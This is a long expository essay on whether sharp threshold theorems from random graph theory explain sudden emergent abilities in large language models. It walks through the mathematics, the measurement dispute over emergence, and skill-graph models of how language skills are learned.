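# Do sharp threshold theorems apply to the abilities of trained neural networks?

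## Why would anyone expect AI abilities to appear at a sharp threshold?

A large random system has a sharp threshold when a small increase in the number of its parts takes some property of the whole from almost never true to almost always true. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi began studying such changes around 1960, in networks with randomly placed links. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the idea twice, in the 1980s and again after 2022, to argue that a smoothly growing system may gain an ability all at once. If the argument holds, it is hard to predict from tests on one model what a slightly larger one can do.

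### Points joined at random

A random graph can be made from a thousand points by tossing a biased coin for each pair and drawing a line between the two if it lands heads. Mathematicians call the points nodes and the lines edges. When the chance of heads is 1 in 2,000, the graph has about 250 edges, which form scattered pairs and short chains. At 1 in 500 it has about a thousand edges, and one connected piece contains roughly 800 of the nodes. The change comes near 1 in 1,000, where each node has one edge on average. *Threshold Phenomena for Random Discrete Structures* (Park, 2023) gives the general result: below that average, the largest piece grows only like the logarithm of the number of nodes, while above it a single piece, called the giant component, holds a fixed share of all the nodes, however large the graph.

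Describing other systems in the same way requires a few terms. An element is a part that is either present or absent, such as an edge between two points. The density, p, is the probability that an element is present. A property is monotone if adding elements can never destroy it. Connectedness, meaning that a path of edges leads from any point to any other, is monotone because an extra edge cannot break a path. Having an odd number of heads in a series of coin tosses, where each head counts as an element, is not monotone because one more head makes the number even.

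*Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) uses the monotone property "at least a third of the tosses are heads" to show how fast a probability can climb. With 100 tosses, the chance of reaching a third rises from 10% to 90% as p, the probability of heads on each toss, goes from about 0.28 to 0.40. With a million tosses, the same rise happens between 0.3327 and 0.3339. The range of p over which the chance rises from 10% to 90% is called the window. A threshold is sharp when the window is small compared with p and becomes relatively smaller as the system grows.

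Not every monotone property has a sharp threshold. Some have a coarse one, such as the property that a random graph contains three points all joined to one another. By the formula Perkins gives for such triangles, p has to rise almost threefold to take the probability from 10% to 90%, whether the graph has a thousand points or a billion.

### Huberman and Hogg, 1987

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of the Xerox PARC research laboratory, applied this kind of mathematics to AI in a 1987 paper, *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In physics, a phase transition is a sudden change in a material, such as water freezing. Huberman and Hogg predicted that large AI systems would change abruptly from disjointed parts to coherent structures as the connections among the parts multiplied.

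Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the models behind the prediction. In the simplest model, one process starts a cascade in which each process sets off z others on average. When z is below 1, the cascade dies out after an average of 1/(1 − z) processes. That average is 2 when z is 0.5, 10 when z is 0.9, and 100 when z is 0.99, and it becomes infinite at z = 1.

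Huberman and Hogg applied this to a program that searches for the one correct path through a branching tree of choices, using a rule of thumb to discard most wrong branches. Suppose ten branches leave every fork and the tree is 100 levels deep. If each wrong branch has a 9% chance of being kept, z is 0.9 and the program examines fewer than 500 nodes on average. If the chance is 11%, z is 1.1 and the program examines several hundred thousand. A slightly better rule can therefore make the search far shorter, which is the nearest thing in the 1987 work to an ability that appears suddenly.

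In another model by Hogg and his colleagues, signals move through a network, and activity that starts at one spot can spread without limit once the average number of links per node passes 1. When they simulated networks of 100 nodes, the change came somewhat later and more gradually than the theory of infinite networks predicts.

All of this work concerned hand-built programs that did not learn. The jumps were in how much computation a search took or how far a signal spread. Luu finds them unsurprising, since the models closely resemble random graphs and other systems that physicists and mathematicians already knew to have such jumps. The work therefore showed that one can build an AI program with a threshold, but not that AI systems in general have one.

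Later work developed the idea mostly as a theory of hard problems. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor generated random graphs and checked whether each contained a closed tour through every node. The share that did rose steeply from almost 0 to almost 1 near the density that theory predicts, and more steeply in larger graphs. The problems were also hardest for their search program around that density. However, this threshold was a property of the problems, not of the program that solved them.

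### Language models and the revival of 2022

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the parameters step by step, using enormous amounts of text, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The loss measures how badly the model predicts.

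Loss falls in a remarkably regular way as models grow. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, quote the formula that fits Chinchilla, a family of models from the company DeepMind:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.61 represents the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms represent the model's own shortfall, which falls by roughly half when both N and D increase tenfold. This kind of formula is called a scaling law, and this one has no jumps.

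Performance on some tasks looked different. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Their best-known case was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion.

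Results on Word in Context, a test of what a word means in its surroundings, show better why people found this unsettling. GPT-3 failed the test at its full size of 175 billion parameters when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the network's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and the same general design, then beat chance, which nobody had predicted from the smaller models.

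Wei and colleagues described the pattern as a phase transition, citing Huberman and Hogg for the term. This connected the old prediction to new observations. The review *Emergence* (2025) counts more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper and says it made the talk of a phase transition in AI "concrete and rigorous". That is too generous, because the 2022 paper has curves with a flat part and a steep part but no model of parts and connections from which a transition would follow.

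Others drew larger conclusions. The forum post *emergent abilities of large language models linkpost* takes the paper as strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps, although its writer had previously argued against a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap by AI to general intelligence. The essay *Intelligence is not Artificial* draws directly on Huberman and Hogg and supposes that any machine on its way to superhuman intelligence would pass through a sequence of phase transitions.

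The 2022 paper also gives evidence that parameter count alone does not determine where a threshold lies. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. In the random-graph picture, parameter count therefore cannot be treated as the density, and is at most one of several things that raise it.

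### The dispute over measurement

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued for a simpler explanation, that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and is scored by exact match, so a single wrong token means a score of zero. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

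| Accuracy per token | Average tokens right out of ten | Exact match on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% barely changes the exact-match score on a ten-token answer, while the smaller increase from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer are not, but the curve has much the same shape as the published ones.

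They then tested the idea on GPT-3 and related models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the jump became a steady improvement. They also enlarged the test set, because an accuracy of one in a thousand looks like zero on a hundred questions, and found that even the smallest model scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had marked as emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. The three researchers also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks that improve smoothly, by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

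The sum in the table closely resembles the threshold argument. If each correct token counts as an element, exact match is the monotone property that all ten are present. Both explanations derive a steep rise from a smooth one, but the elements here are tokens in the answer, while the threshold argument places them inside the network. The rise is also less sudden than it looks. To go from 10% to 90% exact match, the error per token must fall from about 21% to about 1%, a factor of nearly 20. If errors halved with each tenfold increase in scale, that would take more than four such increases.

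Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can make steady gains look like emergence. They found that loss on six emergent tasks improved even in small models whose scores stayed flat. But they called this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking is also a step function, because the model scores 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. When they scored LaMDA on the probabilities it gave to the options, its jumps disappeared too.

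*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a different result from the same kind of test on two large sets of exam questions. Performance began to improve once training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy or the probability of the correct choice. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic likewise said that some jumps remain under continuous measures. Jason Wei defended the idea of sharp jumps on different grounds, arguing that only a fully correct answer matters in arithmetic.

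Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that emergent abilities cannot exist. Arora and Goyal hold that most tasks improve gradually with scale and prefer the phrase "slow emergence". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested. It is safest to treat a jump in a test score as weak evidence of a threshold inside the network. A smooth score is not strong evidence against one either, because an average over many questions can hide abrupt changes on each. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of test scores, so it looks for continuous internal measures instead, and reports discontinuities there.

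### The argument step by step

Put together, the mathematics and the observations suggest an argument that neither the 1987 nor the 2022 paper states in full:

1. An ability of a language model depends on many elements, pieces of knowledge or mechanism that are each present or absent.
2. As models grow and train on more text, these elements accumulate smoothly, so the density p rises smoothly.
3. The ability is a monotone property of the elements: adding more of them never destroys it.
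4. Therefore the ability appears suddenly, within a narrow range of p.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. For example, edges accumulate smoothly in a random graph and containing a triangle is a monotone property, but the threshold for containing a triangle is coarse. Step 4 requires the sharp threshold theorems, whose standard forms also assume that the elements are present independently of one another, that they are interchangeable (a condition called symmetry), and that there are very many of them.

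Premise 1 is the hardest to check directly, because nobody has a list of the elements. It can be made definite with a skill graph, which links each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it, or by comparing real networks with random-graph predictions. Premise 2 is doubtful if models learn skills in clumps or must learn one skill before another, because the elements would then not be independent. Premise 3 is false wherever further training destroys an ability the model already had. The step from the premises to the conclusion also depends on symmetry and size. Without symmetry, a few indispensable elements could control an ability by themselves. In a network of finite size, even a sharp threshold has a window of some width, which may be wide enough for people to see the ability coming.

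## What do the sharp threshold theorems prove, and where does each assumption enter?

The theorems behind the argument all start with n elements, each present independently with probability p. Let f(p) be the probability that the resulting collection has a given monotone property. Unless the property always holds or never holds, f increases from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. The theorems concern how steeply it rises in between.

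### A threshold for every monotone property

The most general result does not assume symmetry. A property's critical density is the value of p at which the property holds with probability 1/2. In *Threshold Functions*, Bollobás and Thomason (1986) proved that every monotone property almost certainly fails when p is many times smaller than its critical density and almost certainly holds when p is many times larger.

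Perkins gives a short modern proof. Suppose a property holds with probability 10% at density p, and 22 independent collections drawn at that density are pooled. Adding elements cannot destroy the property, so the pool has it if any of the collections does. The chance that none does is 0.9^22, just under 10%. Each element is in the pool with probability at most 22p. Multiplying the density by 22 therefore always raises the property's probability from 10% to at least 90%.

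For some properties, no smaller factor is enough. Take the property "at least one element is present", which is monotone and has interchangeable elements. When n is large and p = c/n, its probability is close to 1 − e^(−c). To go from 10% to 90%, c has to rise from 0.105 to 2.30, a factor of nearly 22, whether there are a thousand elements or a billion. If an ability behaved like this, it would not appear suddenly, because the density of its elements would have to grow more than twentyfold for the ability to go from rare to common. Bollobás and Thomason guarantee a threshold, but it may well be coarse.

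### What symmetry adds

Friedgut and Kalai (1996) added the assumption of symmetry. In *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, they proved that every symmetric monotone property of n elements has a window at most C/log n wide, where the constant C is the same for all such properties.

Symmetry here means that for any two elements, some rearrangement of the whole collection moves the first to the place of the second without changing the property. Graph properties are always symmetric in this sense, because renaming the nodes can carry any edge to any other, and the names don't affect properties such as whether the graph is connected. This condition is weaker than requiring every rearrangement to preserve the property. Renaming the nodes, for example, cannot produce every rearrangement of the edges, because two edges that share a node still share one afterward.

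The bound shrinks slowly, because halving it requires squaring the number of elements. It is a worst case, though, and many properties have much narrower windows. The window for "at least a third of the tosses are heads" shrinks like 1/√n, which is why a million tosses gave such a narrow one. Kalai and Mossel (2017) note in *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* that no bound of a smaller order than 1/log n can hold for symmetric properties in general. Rossignol (2005) improved the general bound in *Threshold for Monotone Symmetric Properties Through a Logarithmic Sobolev Inequality* by using a better estimate of the largest influence.

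Graph properties are unchanged by more rearrangements than the theorem requires, and their worst-case windows are narrower. Alon reports in *Discrete Mathematics* that Bourgain and Kalai showed that the window of a monotone graph property is at most about 1/(log n)². If every rearrangement leaves a property unchanged, only the number of elements present can matter, and the window is at most of order 1/√n. How suddenly an ability could appear therefore depends on both the number of its elements and how nearly interchangeable they are.

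### The slope equals the sum of the influences

Duminil-Copin (2018), in *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics*, sets out a proof of the 1/log n bound in four steps. It begins with a formula that Grigory Margulis and Lucio Russo found separately. An element is pivotal when changing it, with all the others left alone, would change whether the property holds. Its influence is the probability that it is pivotal. If I₁ to Iₙ are the influences of the n elements, then the slope of f is their sum:

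f′(p) = I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ

We can see why by giving each element its own coin. Raising the chance of heads on coin i by a tiny amount h matters only when element i is pivotal, so it raises the probability of the property by h times Iᵢ. Raising the chance of heads on every coin by h raises that probability by the sum of these gains.

For three elements and the property "at least two are present", f(p) is 3p² − 2p³. An element is pivotal when exactly one of the other two is present, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The three influences add up to 6p(1 − p), which is the slope of f.

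The formula depends on independence. In Condorcet's jury theorem, which Kalai and Mossel retell, each voter independently has a slightly better than even chance of picking the right one of two candidates, and with enough voters the majority is almost certainly right. If all the voters instead copy the same newspaper, the majority is right exactly when the newspaper is, so f(p) = p, and the window runs from 0.1 to 0.9 however many people vote. With three or more voters, no single voter is ever pivotal, so the influences add up to 0 while the slope is 1, and the formula fails. Duminil-Copin's lectures extend the theory to some kinds of dependent elements, but no extension can make exact copies behave like independent voters.

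The formula also needs monotonicity, because it assumes that adding a pivotal element always creates the property and never destroys it. The property "an odd number of heads" in n tosses is not monotone. Every toss is always pivotal, so the influences add up to n, the largest possible total, but the slope at p = 1/2 is 0 because an extra head destroys the property as often as it creates it. In general, the slope is the total influence from creating the property minus the total influence from destroying it, so a property that extra elements only rarely destroy can keep most of its steepness.

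### Many small influences make a steep slope

An element with a small influence adds little to the slope. One might therefore expect a property with only small influences to rise gently, but the opposite is true. Talagrand (1994), in *On Russo's Approximate Zero-One Law*, put a number on an earlier principle of Russo's, that the probability of a monotone property rises steeply if the property depends little on any one element. For densities that are not close to 0 or 1, his inequality implies that if no influence is larger than δ, then

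I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ ≥ a · log(1/δ) · f(1 − f)

Here a is a positive constant. The factor f(1 − f) measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is largest, at 1/4, when the property holds with probability 1/2, and falls to 0 when the property is certain to hold or to fail.

If one voter's choice settles the election, that voter has influence 1 and the others have influence 0, so the total influence is 1. In a majority vote among 101 people who each toss a fair coin, a given voter is pivotal only about 8% of the time, but the total influence is about 8. When no voter has much influence alone, the total must be larger for the outcome to be equally uncertain.

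The proof splits the property into components, one for each possible set of elements. At p = 1/2, the squared sizes of the components, called their weights, add up to f(1 − f). The sum of the influences is four times the total obtained by multiplying each weight by the number of elements in its set, so it can be small only if most of the weight lies on small sets. An element with small influence is rarely pivotal, so its effect is a function that is zero in nearly all cases. An inequality due to Aline Bonami and William Beckner implies that such a function has little weight on small sets. If every influence is small, most of the property's weight therefore can't lie on small sets, and the sum of the influences can't be small.

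Talagrand's inequality assumes independence but not symmetry, so it also covers properties whose elements differ in importance, provided that none is very important. That makes it more useful for thinking about AI than Friedgut and Kalai's theorem, because the parts of a trained network are unlikely to be exactly interchangeable.

### Symmetry and the final calculation

Symmetry is a convenient way to show that influences are small without computing any of them. If a reshuffling moves one element into the place of another and leaves the property unchanged, the two elements must have the same influence. So in a symmetric property all n influences are equal. If each is at least (log n)/n, they add up to at least log n. If each is smaller than that, Talagrand's inequality gives a sum of at least a · log n · f(1 − f), with a slightly smaller a. In both cases

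f′(p) ≥ a · log n · f(1 − f)

No such result holds without symmetry or some other limit on the influences. For example, the property "element 1 is present" is monotone, and there can be any number of independent elements, but f(p) = p, so the window again runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Such a rule is called a dictator in voting theory. A network in which one mechanism was both necessary and sufficient for an ability would fit that description.

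Dividing both sides by f(1 − f) makes the left side the rate at which the logarithm of the odds, f/(1 − f), grows with p. This rate is at least a · log n. As f rises from 10% to 90%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, and their natural logarithm rises by about 4.4. The density therefore has to rise by at most 4.4/(a · log n), so C is 4.4/a. The assumption of large size enters through the log n in the denominator. When n is small, the bound can be wider than the whole range of densities from 0 to 1, and then it excludes nothing.

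The assumption that each element is either present or absent can be dropped. Kalai and Mossel let each element take any of several values, as when voters choose among several candidates, and showed that for nearly every mix of probabilities one outcome is almost certain. With n elements, the exceptions make up at most about log log n / log n of all mixes. Lepsveridze and Lin (2025), in *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions*, reduced this bound to order 1/log n and showed that the order cannot be improved. Mechanisms that a network can learn badly, partly or well would therefore not by themselves prevent the theorems from applying. The extended theorems still assume independence, symmetry and a suitable form of monotonicity.

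### Triangles and the two meanings of "sharp"

The title of Friedgut and Kalai's paper seems to contradict the earlier example of containing a triangle, which is a monotone graph property with a coarse threshold.

A graph with n nodes has about n³/6 sets of three nodes, and each set forms a triangle with probability p³. At p = c/n, the expected number of triangles is therefore about c³/6, regardless of n. As n grows, the actual number comes to follow the Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of rare and nearly independent events, so the probability of having no triangle tends to exp(−c³/6). The probability of having at least one tends to

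1 − exp(−c³/6)

This probability is 10% at c = 0.86, 50% at c = 1.61 and 90% at c = 2.40. The formula doesn't depend on the number of nodes, so going from 10% to 90% takes the same almost threefold rise in p in any large graph.

The contradiction disappears because Friedgut and Kalai's theorem bounds the window's absolute width. The window for triangles runs from 0.86/n to 2.40/n. Its width, 1.54/n, shrinks to zero as n grows, so the threshold is sharp in their sense. But the density itself shrinks at the same rate, so the window does not narrow relative to it. A graph with a thousand nodes has about half a million possible edges, so even with C = 1 the bound would allow a window of 0.076. The real window is about 0.0015 wide and lies near a density of 0.0016, so the theorem is true here but gives almost no information.

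Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman (2018), in *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms*, call the critical density "the correct yardstick" for the width. This choice matters for connectedness. At p = (log n + c)/n, the probability that a graph is connected tends to exp(−exp(−c)), so the window is about 3.1/n wide, twice the width of the window for triangles. Connectedness still has a sharp threshold, because its critical density is about (log n)/n and the window becomes an ever smaller fraction of that density as n grows.

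When the critical density is a moderate fraction such as 1/3, the two ways of measuring give the same answer and the 1/log n bound is meaningful. But the critical density is tiny for most well-known properties of random graphs, and we then need a different theorem to determine whether the threshold is sharp.

### Which thresholds are coarse

The steepness of a rise relative to p is p times its slope. By the Margulis–Russo formula, this equals the average number of elements that are present and pivotal, where an element is pivotal if removing it would destroy the property. When the property is containing a triangle, there are never more than three such elements. If a graph has a single triangle, removing any of its three edges destroys the property, and if it has two separate triangles, no single removal does. In a graph that is only just connected, many nodes are attached by a single edge,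 and removing that edge disconnects the graph. The number of these nodes grows like log n, and so does the relative steepness.

*Sharp thresholds of graph properties, and the k-sat problem* (Friedgut and Bourgain, 1999) turned this contrast into a general theorem. Friedgut proved that if a monotone graph property has a coarse threshold, then it is nearly the same as the property of containing at least one graph from a fixed list of graphs of limited size. Coarse properties are local in this sense, since a small piece of the graph is enough to establish them. In Alon's examples, containing five separate triangles has a coarse threshold, while needing more than ten colours to colour the nodes so that no edge joins two of the same colour has a sharp one, because typically no small piece of the graph forces an eleventh colour.

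Bourgain's appendix to the paper drops the assumption of symmetry, which makes it the result closest to what an argument about AI needs. It applies when the critical density is very small and the relative steepness stays below some limit. Then, as Bal (2013) explains in *On Sharp Thresholds of Monotone Properties*, either a noticeable share of the collections contain a small set of elements that is sufficient for the property, or the presence of some small set noticeably raises the property's probability. The maximum size of the set depends on the limit and not on n. Bal adds that Hamed Hatami later strengthened the conclusion by showing that there is always a set whose presence makes the property almost certain. This set may be much larger, but its size is still independent of n.

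The contrapositive gives a test for sharpness at low densities. If no small group of elements makes much difference to an ability, its threshold must be sharp. The theorem doesn't determine whether the threshold is sharp when a handful of elements can nearly guarantee the ability.

Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman limit how sharp a threshold can be, also without assuming symmetry. Call a set minimal if it has the property but loses it when any one element is removed. If no minimal set has more than k elements, then at most k elements can be present and pivotal at once, which limits the relative steepness. The density must therefore rise by a factor of at least 5^(1/k) to take the probability from 10% to 50%.

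| Size of the largest minimal set | Smallest rise in density from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% |

For triangles, where k is 3, the actual rise is 87%. By the limits in the table, an ability that needs only a few pieces of knowledge, such as three, cannot appear within a narrow range of density, however large the network is. An ability that needs a thousand could, but needing many pieces does not guarantee a narrow range.

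None of these results gives the critical density. The best general tool for estimating it is a theorem of Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham, which settled a conjecture of Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai. For many properties, one can easily show that the critical density is at least some value q by counting expected occurrences. Park and Pham showed that the critical density exceeds the best bound of this kind by at most a factor of a constant times the logarithm of the size of the largest minimal set with the property.

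Mathematicians can know that a threshold is sharp before they know exactly where it is. Perkins describes a case involving Latin squares, grids of numbers in which no row or column repeats an entry. Each cell receives a random list of permitted numbers, and the question is when some Latin square obeys all the lists. Ashwin Sah, Mehtaab Sawhney and Michael Simkin located the critical density only roughly, but their result, combined with Friedgut's theorem, was enough to show that the threshold was sharp. An AI forecaster could likewise have good reason to expect a jump but only a vague idea of the scale at which it would come.

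### What an application to AI has to specify

To apply any of these theorems to AI, one has to specify the elements, p, the property, the source of randomness, and the quantity that tends to infinity. All five are clear in the exact-match calculation, which is a rare case. Its elements are correct tokens, p is the accuracy per token, and the property is that the whole answer matches. The randomness is in which tokens the model gets wrong, and the quantity that could grow is the length of the answer. Each choice is harder when the elements are inside a network.

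The choice of elements affects which theorem is relevant. If the elements are facts, a capable model may hold a large share of those that matter to an ability. The density is then moderate, and Friedgut and Kalai's bound can be informative. If the elements are links between pairs of facts, only a tiny share of the possible links is likely to exist, so the argument has to use Friedgut's or Bourgain's theorem.

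The density p also has to be tied to something developers increase, such as computing power, because all the theorems give the width of the window in terms of p. If p rose by 0.02 with each tenfold increase in computing power, a window of 0.04 would span a hundredfold increase. An ability could then have a sharp threshold in the mathematical sense and still take several generations of models to appear.

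The theorems require a property that either holds or doesn't, but test scores come in degrees. "The model can add three-digit numbers" becomes such a property only after someone sets a cutoff, such as 90% of sums correct. We also need to know roughly how many elements are enough to meet the cutoff, because the size of the minimal sets limits how narrow the threshold window can be.

In a random graph, f(p) is the share of many independently drawn graphs that have the property. For a neural network, the randomness may come from the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Then f(p) is the share of training runs that would produce the ability, though a developer usually trains one large model at a given size. If the randomness comes from the choice of test questions, f(p) is the average score of a single model. A steep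 rise in one does not imply a steep rise in the other.

A single growing system can jump without having a sharp threshold. Perkins describes a way to grow one random graph. Each pair of nodes gets a random number between 0 and 1, and as the density p rises from 0, each edge is added when p reaches its number. Every monotone property, even one with a coarse threshold such as containing a triangle, then appears at one exact density, when a single edge is added. That density varies widely between runs if the threshold is coarse, but is nearly the same in every run if it is sharp. An abrupt gain during one training run is therefore not evidence of a sharp threshold. A sharp threshold would make an ability arrive at a more consistent point from run to run, which would make it easier to forecast once somebody had located the threshold.

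Counting a graph's isolated nodes can show when it is close to becoming connected. Erdős and Rényi proved that, in almost every large graph grown this way, the edge that reaches the last isolated node also makes the graph connected. To get a similar warning for an AI ability, we would need to know which missing elements hold it back.

Finally, a threshold can be called sharp or coarse only over a sequence of ever larger systems, so the property has to make sense at every size. Connectivity does, because a larger graph has more nodes to connect. Many AI abilities, such as three-digit addition, are fixed tasks. If the same few dozen elements are enough for that task in a small model and a huge one, the minimal sets do not grow with the network, and the window cannot keep shrinking relative to p. The threshold could keep getting sharper only for an ability that uses more elements as the system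 grows, such as completing ever longer chains of reasoning without a mistake.

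## Do random-graph models of language skills predict a jump?

Sharp threshold theorems describe how quickly the probability of an event rises, but not how much of the system changes when the event happens. To measure how far the change has gone, we need an order parameter, such as the share of a graph's nodes in the giant component.

Let c be the average number of links per node in a large random graph, and S the share of nodes in the giant component. A node lies outside the component if none of its links leads into it. On average cS of its links do, and because the links are independent, the chance that none does is exp(−cS). The share inside is therefore

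S = 1 − exp(−cS)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. Above 1 there is a second solution, which grows continuously from zero, reaching 18% at c = 1.1, 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2. The existence of a giant component has a sharp threshold at c = 1, but its size does not jump there.

The same graph has a sharp threshold at which the giant component reaches any given share of the nodes. In a very large graph, the component almost certainly holds less than half of the nodes when c is just below 1.39, and more than half when c is just above it. The threshold for a tenth of the nodes is 1.05, and for nine tenths it is 2.56. Although each threshold is sharp, the component's share of the nodes rises smoothly from a tenth to nine tenths as c more than doubles.

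When researchers define an ability by a pass mark, a sharp threshold therefore makes separate training runs reach the mark at nearly the same density, but it does not make their scores jump. Scores would jump only if pass marks of 30%, 50% and 80% all had the same threshold. Three groups have built random-graph models of how language skills accumulate, and they reach different answers on this point.

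### Gradual gains from random combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal built their theory on a skill graph, which links texts to the skills they require. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader must understand pronouns and the word "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. A multiple-choice question, such as who feared violence, can test whether a model has understood the text. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on such questions closely follow the excess loss, which is the part of the loss in the Chinchilla formula that comes from the model's own shortcomings.

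They also assume that each text needs k skills drawn at random. A model's competence at a skill is the share of texts needing that skill on which it answers correctly. Competence is therefore defined as a matter of degree, unlike the elements of the threshold argument.

Nobody knows which texts a model gets wrong. If the mistakes were random, every skill would have about the same error rate. But the model has trained on text from the same source, so its mistakes could be concentrated on particular skills. Arora and Goyal therefore allow for the worst case by letting the texts with mistakes be any set that makes up a share θ of the total.

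Their Theorem 8 shows that even the worst set cannot hit many skills hard. Suppose a share α of the skills had β times its fair share of the links to wrongly answered texts. For one particular set of texts and one particular set of skills, the chance that random links come out so lopsided is about 2^(−kθND), where N is the number of texts and

D = βα log β + (1 − βα) log[(1 − βα)/(1 − α)]

There are about 2^(H(θ)N) ways to choose the wrong texts, where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), with logarithms to base 2. There are far fewer skills than texts, so the number of ways to choose the skills hardly matters. If kθD is larger than H(θ), the expected number of lopsided combinations is close to zero, and almost every random skill graph has none. This counting argument doesn't use a sharp threshold theorem, influences or pivotal elements.

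The table gives solutions to this condition for texts that need eight skills each. Each entry is the highest error rate the theorem allows for the best-performing 80% of skills or skill groups.

| Texts with a mistake | Single skills | Pairs of skills | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 98% | no guarantee |
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

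The columns for pairs and fours come from joining texts together. Two joined texts are about twice as likely as one to contain a mistake, but we can treat them as drawing eight random pairs of skills, where one text draws eight single skills. The calculation for pairs is therefore the same as for single skills, but with twice the error share. By Corollary 13, a model with half the loss gets the same guarantee for pairs that the old model had for single skills.

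Halving the excess loss takes about a tenfold increase in parameters and data, so each row of the table represents one such increase. In what Arora and Goyal call slow emergence, a model that is good at single skills should be about as good at pairs of skills after one tenfold increase, and at groups of four after another.

Slow improvement can still lead a model to combine skills in ways it never saw in training. Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills, in which a model trained on 10 billion tokens handles individual skills well. With 10 trillion tokens, it would handle most groups of eight. There are 10^32 such groups, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. An observer might be surprised when a model first combines eight skills, even though the theory predicts no jump.

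The theory could hardly have predicted a jump, because it assumes the smooth scaling law and derives a smooth bound from it. It doesn't rule jumps out either, since the error rate for one skill could drop suddenly while staying below the bound, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the remaining 20% of skills. Arora and Goyal's result is evidence that abilities can grow gradually and still extend far beyond the training text, but it doesn't settle whether any particular ability will.

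### Peeling, and a jump that is real

Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, kept the skill graph but replaced the scaling law with a rule for learning. Their learner goes through its training texts repeatedly, and it learns a skill from a text only when that is the only skill in the text it does not yet know. Learning one skill can leave other texts with a single unknown skill, which the learner can then learn. This rule, called peeling, comes from error-correcting codes, where a receiver can restore a lost symbol from any check that has only one symbol missing.

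Suppose a text needs c skills on average (c no longer means links per node), and there are R training texts for every skill. Liao and colleagues derive the equation

p = 1 − exp(−c · exp(−cR(1 − p)))

Here p is the learner's error rate, the probability that a new text contains at least one skill the learner has not learned, rather than a density. A given skill occurs in cR training texts on average, and each of them teaches it with probability 1 − p, the chance that everything else in the text is already known. The inner exponential, exp(−cR(1 − p)), is therefore the chance that no text teaches the skill, which is also the share of skills still unknown at the end. Multiplying by c gives the average number of unknown skills in a new text, and the outer exponential is the chance that there are none.

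The learner starts out knowing nothing, so p begins at 1 and falls until it reaches a solution of the equation. For c = 5, the solutions are as follows.

| Texts per skill (R) | Skills learned | Average gain from one free skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4% | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 2.4 | 18% | 5.6 |
| 2.45 | 21% | 16 |
| 2.46 | over 99.99% | |

At R = 2.457, the share of skills learned jumps from about 23% to almost 100%. The change on a test is even larger, from fewer than 2% of new texts understood at R = 2.4 to more than 99.99% at R = 2.5. Every pass mark between 23% and 99.99% of skills has the same threshold, which distinguishes a jump from a smooth rise.

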